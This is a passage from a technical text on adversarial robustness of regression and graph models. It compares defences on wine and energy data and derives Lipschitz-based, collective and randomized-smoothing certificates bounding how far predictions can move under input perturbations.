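| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Learned attacks | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
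| Purification | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 |

Training on learned attacks cut the worst error on the wine data from 22.47 to 0.96 and raised the error on clean inputs by only 5%. On the energy data, purification gave the best protection against attack but made predictions on clean inputs about 28% worse.

The wine result is less impressive than it looks. Wine scores run from 0 to 10, so an RMSE of 22 means that the undefended predictions were outside the scale. Clipping them to the scale would remove more than half of that error without any retraining. A model that always predicted the average score would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.81 for the red wines in the tests by Tong and colleagues. If the scores here vary about as much, the best defended model is only slightly better than this constant prediction without an attack, and worse under attack.

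The channel also alters each record independently once the model is fixed, so the purification method doesn't use the agreement between records, even if 10,000 of them contain the same shift. A channel for joint attacks could include one unknown common perturbation and estimate it from the whole batch. With 900 independent records and a trusted average, the operator could estimate a shift in one variable to within about 1/√900 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations and subtract it. This would combine the defence with the batch test, but like that test it could mistake a genuine change for an attack, and would then subtract it.

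### A bound on the total deviation

None of these defences rules out a stronger attack. A certificate can, and the simplest one uses the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the prediction per unit of change in the record. For every record,

|dᵢ| ≤ L‖eᵢ‖,

and adding these inequalities gives

|d₁| + … + |dₙ| ≤ L(‖e₁‖ + … + ‖eₙ‖).

The total deviation is therefore at most L times the summed sizes of the perturbations. The signed total can't exceed this either. If each of the n records has its own budget of ε, or all share a common perturbation of size ε, the bound is nLε. If the summed sizes are limited to B, the bound is LB, regardless of the number of records.

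In the three-record example, suppose the model is nowhere steeper than at records 1 and 2, so L = 5. With a separate budget of 0.1 for each record, the bound is 3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, while the first-order worst case is 1.2. The difference comes from record 3, where the model is much flatter. With a pooled limit of 0.3, the bound is also 1.5, and the attacker reaches it by using the whole limit on record 1.

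The bound becomes loose if the model is steep in a region that no record can reach. A slope of 50 there makes L 50 and raises the bound from 1.5 to 15, although the possible damage is the same. Nguyen and Raff object to using one constant for a whole model for this reason. Using a separate constant Lᵢ for the neighbourhood of each record gives the tighter bound L₁‖e₁‖ + … + Lₙ‖eₙ‖, but requires computing n constants.

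L is hard to compute for a neural network. A common shortcut is to take the largest stretch factor of each layer and multiply them together. Suppose one layer multiplies two variables by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together the layers leave both variables unchanged, so the true L is 1, but the shortcut gives 10 × 10 = 100. The overestimate can become very large over many layers.

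The bound also ignores cancellation, which keeps the signed total of the three records to 0.86 under the best common perturbation.

### Predictions that stay stable together

When many predictions depend on one input, an attacker can't cause the worst case for every prediction at once. A collective certificate uses this limit to prove that at least a certain number of predictions remain unchanged under any single attack. Schuchardt and colleagues developed one for classifiers that label every node of a graph, for example by predicting the subject of each paper in a citation network.

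One method starts with an ordinary certificate for each prediction, which gives the smallest number of changes that might alter it. It then identifies which nodes can influence that prediction. In a network with two layers, only nodes up to two links away can do so. A computer program then divides the attacker's budget among the nodes so that as many predictions as possible lose their certificates. All the other predictions are certain to stay the same.

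Suppose three predictions depend on separate parts of a graph, and each is safe against two changes but not necessarily against three. An attacker can make five changes. Checked separately, none of the predictions is guaranteed safe, because the attacker could use all five changes on any one of them. But changing two predictions would take at least six, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least two of the three stay the same.

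Finding the best division exactly is slow for large graphs, so the program lets the attacker break a fraction of a prediction. This slightly overstates what the attacker can do, so the guarantee remains valid. In the example, five changes would break the equivalent of 5/3 predictions and leave 4/3 safe. The actual number of safe predictions must be whole, so at least two are safe.

On Citeseer, a citation network of 2,110 papers, the average certifiable radius for deleted features rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This figure is an average of attack sizes, weighted by the share of predictions certified at each size. A small share that stays certified at large sizes can therefore raise it a great deal, even if the other predictions are certified for far fewer than 351 deletions. For example, if all predictions are certified for 0 to 9 changes and none beyond that, the average is 4.5. If 1% of them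 stay certified up to 1,009 changes, the average becomes 257.

The comparison is easier to interpret when the share of predictions covered is fixed. On Cora-ML, another citation network, separate certificates covered at least half of the predictions for up to 6 deleted features, while the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

The method doesn't help if every prediction depends on the whole input. It also loses its advantage if the attacker can add links, because a new link can bring any node within reach of any other. More generally, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) show in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that combining certificates gains nothing if each one specifies only a radius, because the certificates can't rule out that one perturbation exceeding every radius changes all the predictions. A better result requires information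 about which parts of the input each prediction is sensitive to. Their method therefore covers models in which every output uses the whole input but depends mainly on some parts of it, such as networks that label each pixel of an image.

### What would a certificate for regression bound?

A certificate for regression could count the predictions that move by less than a tolerance θ, or bound the total deviation. Counting unchanged predictions would be pointless, because almost every prediction changes a little under attack.

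Counting the predictions an attacker can move works much as it does for a classifier. If record i has a local Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, moving its prediction by the tolerance θ takes a perturbation of size at least θ/Lᵢ. For the three records, with slopes of 5, 5 and 2 throughout the attacker's reach and θ = 0.25, these sizes are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.125. Suppose the attacker's perturbation sizes can sum to at most 0.15. Certifying each record separately would protect no prediction, since 0.15 is enough to move any one of them. But moving all three would take 0.225, so at least one must stay within the tolerance.

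With own budgets, a collective certificate gains nothing for separate records, because the attacker can reach every separate worst case at once.

For one input with many outputs, the certificate needs a bound on how strongly each input variable affects each output. Let Lₖⱼ be the largest slope of output k with respect to variable j, and let cⱼ be the sum of these slopes over all the outputs. The total deviation is then at most

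c₁|e₁| + c₂|e₂| + …,

which can't exceed ε times the dual norm of the list of cⱼ. For the earlier pair of outputs with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an ℓ2 limit of 1, this bound gives √2, the true joint maximum. But it treats all slopes as positive, so it becomes loose when a variable raises some outputs and lowers others and the attacker wants a signed total.

Randomized smoothing can certify a regression model without knowledge of its slopes. For a classifier, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent label. If the classifier assigns that label to a noisy input with probability q above one half, no perturbation of ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(q) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

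Asking whether a regression model's prediction is at most t turns the model into a classifier. Suppose that when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to a house's data, about 84% of the resulting valuations are at most €320,000. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, the majority answer stays "yes" for every perturbation smaller than σ, so the median valuation can't rise above €320,000. The same reasoning gives a lower limit. The operator has to use the median as the prediction, which may be less accurate than the original model's output, and has to estimate the percentages from a finite number of samples.

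*Collective Robustness Certificates* mentions a 2020 method that certifies object detectors by treating detection as regression and using such medians, but it considers each object separately. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* mentions center smoothing, a closer candidate for joint attacks, which bounds how far a whole list of outputs can move under a chosen distance. If that distance were the sum of absolute differences, center smoothing would directly bound the total deviation.

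A common perturbation calls for a certificate of its own, because bounds for separate records ignore that all the perturbations are equal. The signed total depends on e alone, so one can treat it as a single function

S(e) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ+e) − f(xᵢ)).

If the model is smooth and its gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, each deviation is at most gᵢ·e + H‖e‖²/2. Adding them up gives

S(e) ≤ ε‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖ + nHε²/2.

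For the three records with ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the joint bound is 0.86 + 0.15 = 1.01. Bounding each record separately and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.15 = 1.35. The joint bound is smaller because it adds the gradients before taking the length, so opposite directions cancel. The second term bounds the error of the linear estimate and grows with the square of ε, so the joint bound is most useful for small perturbations. It doesn't apply to piecewise linear networks, whose gradients jump where the pieces meet.
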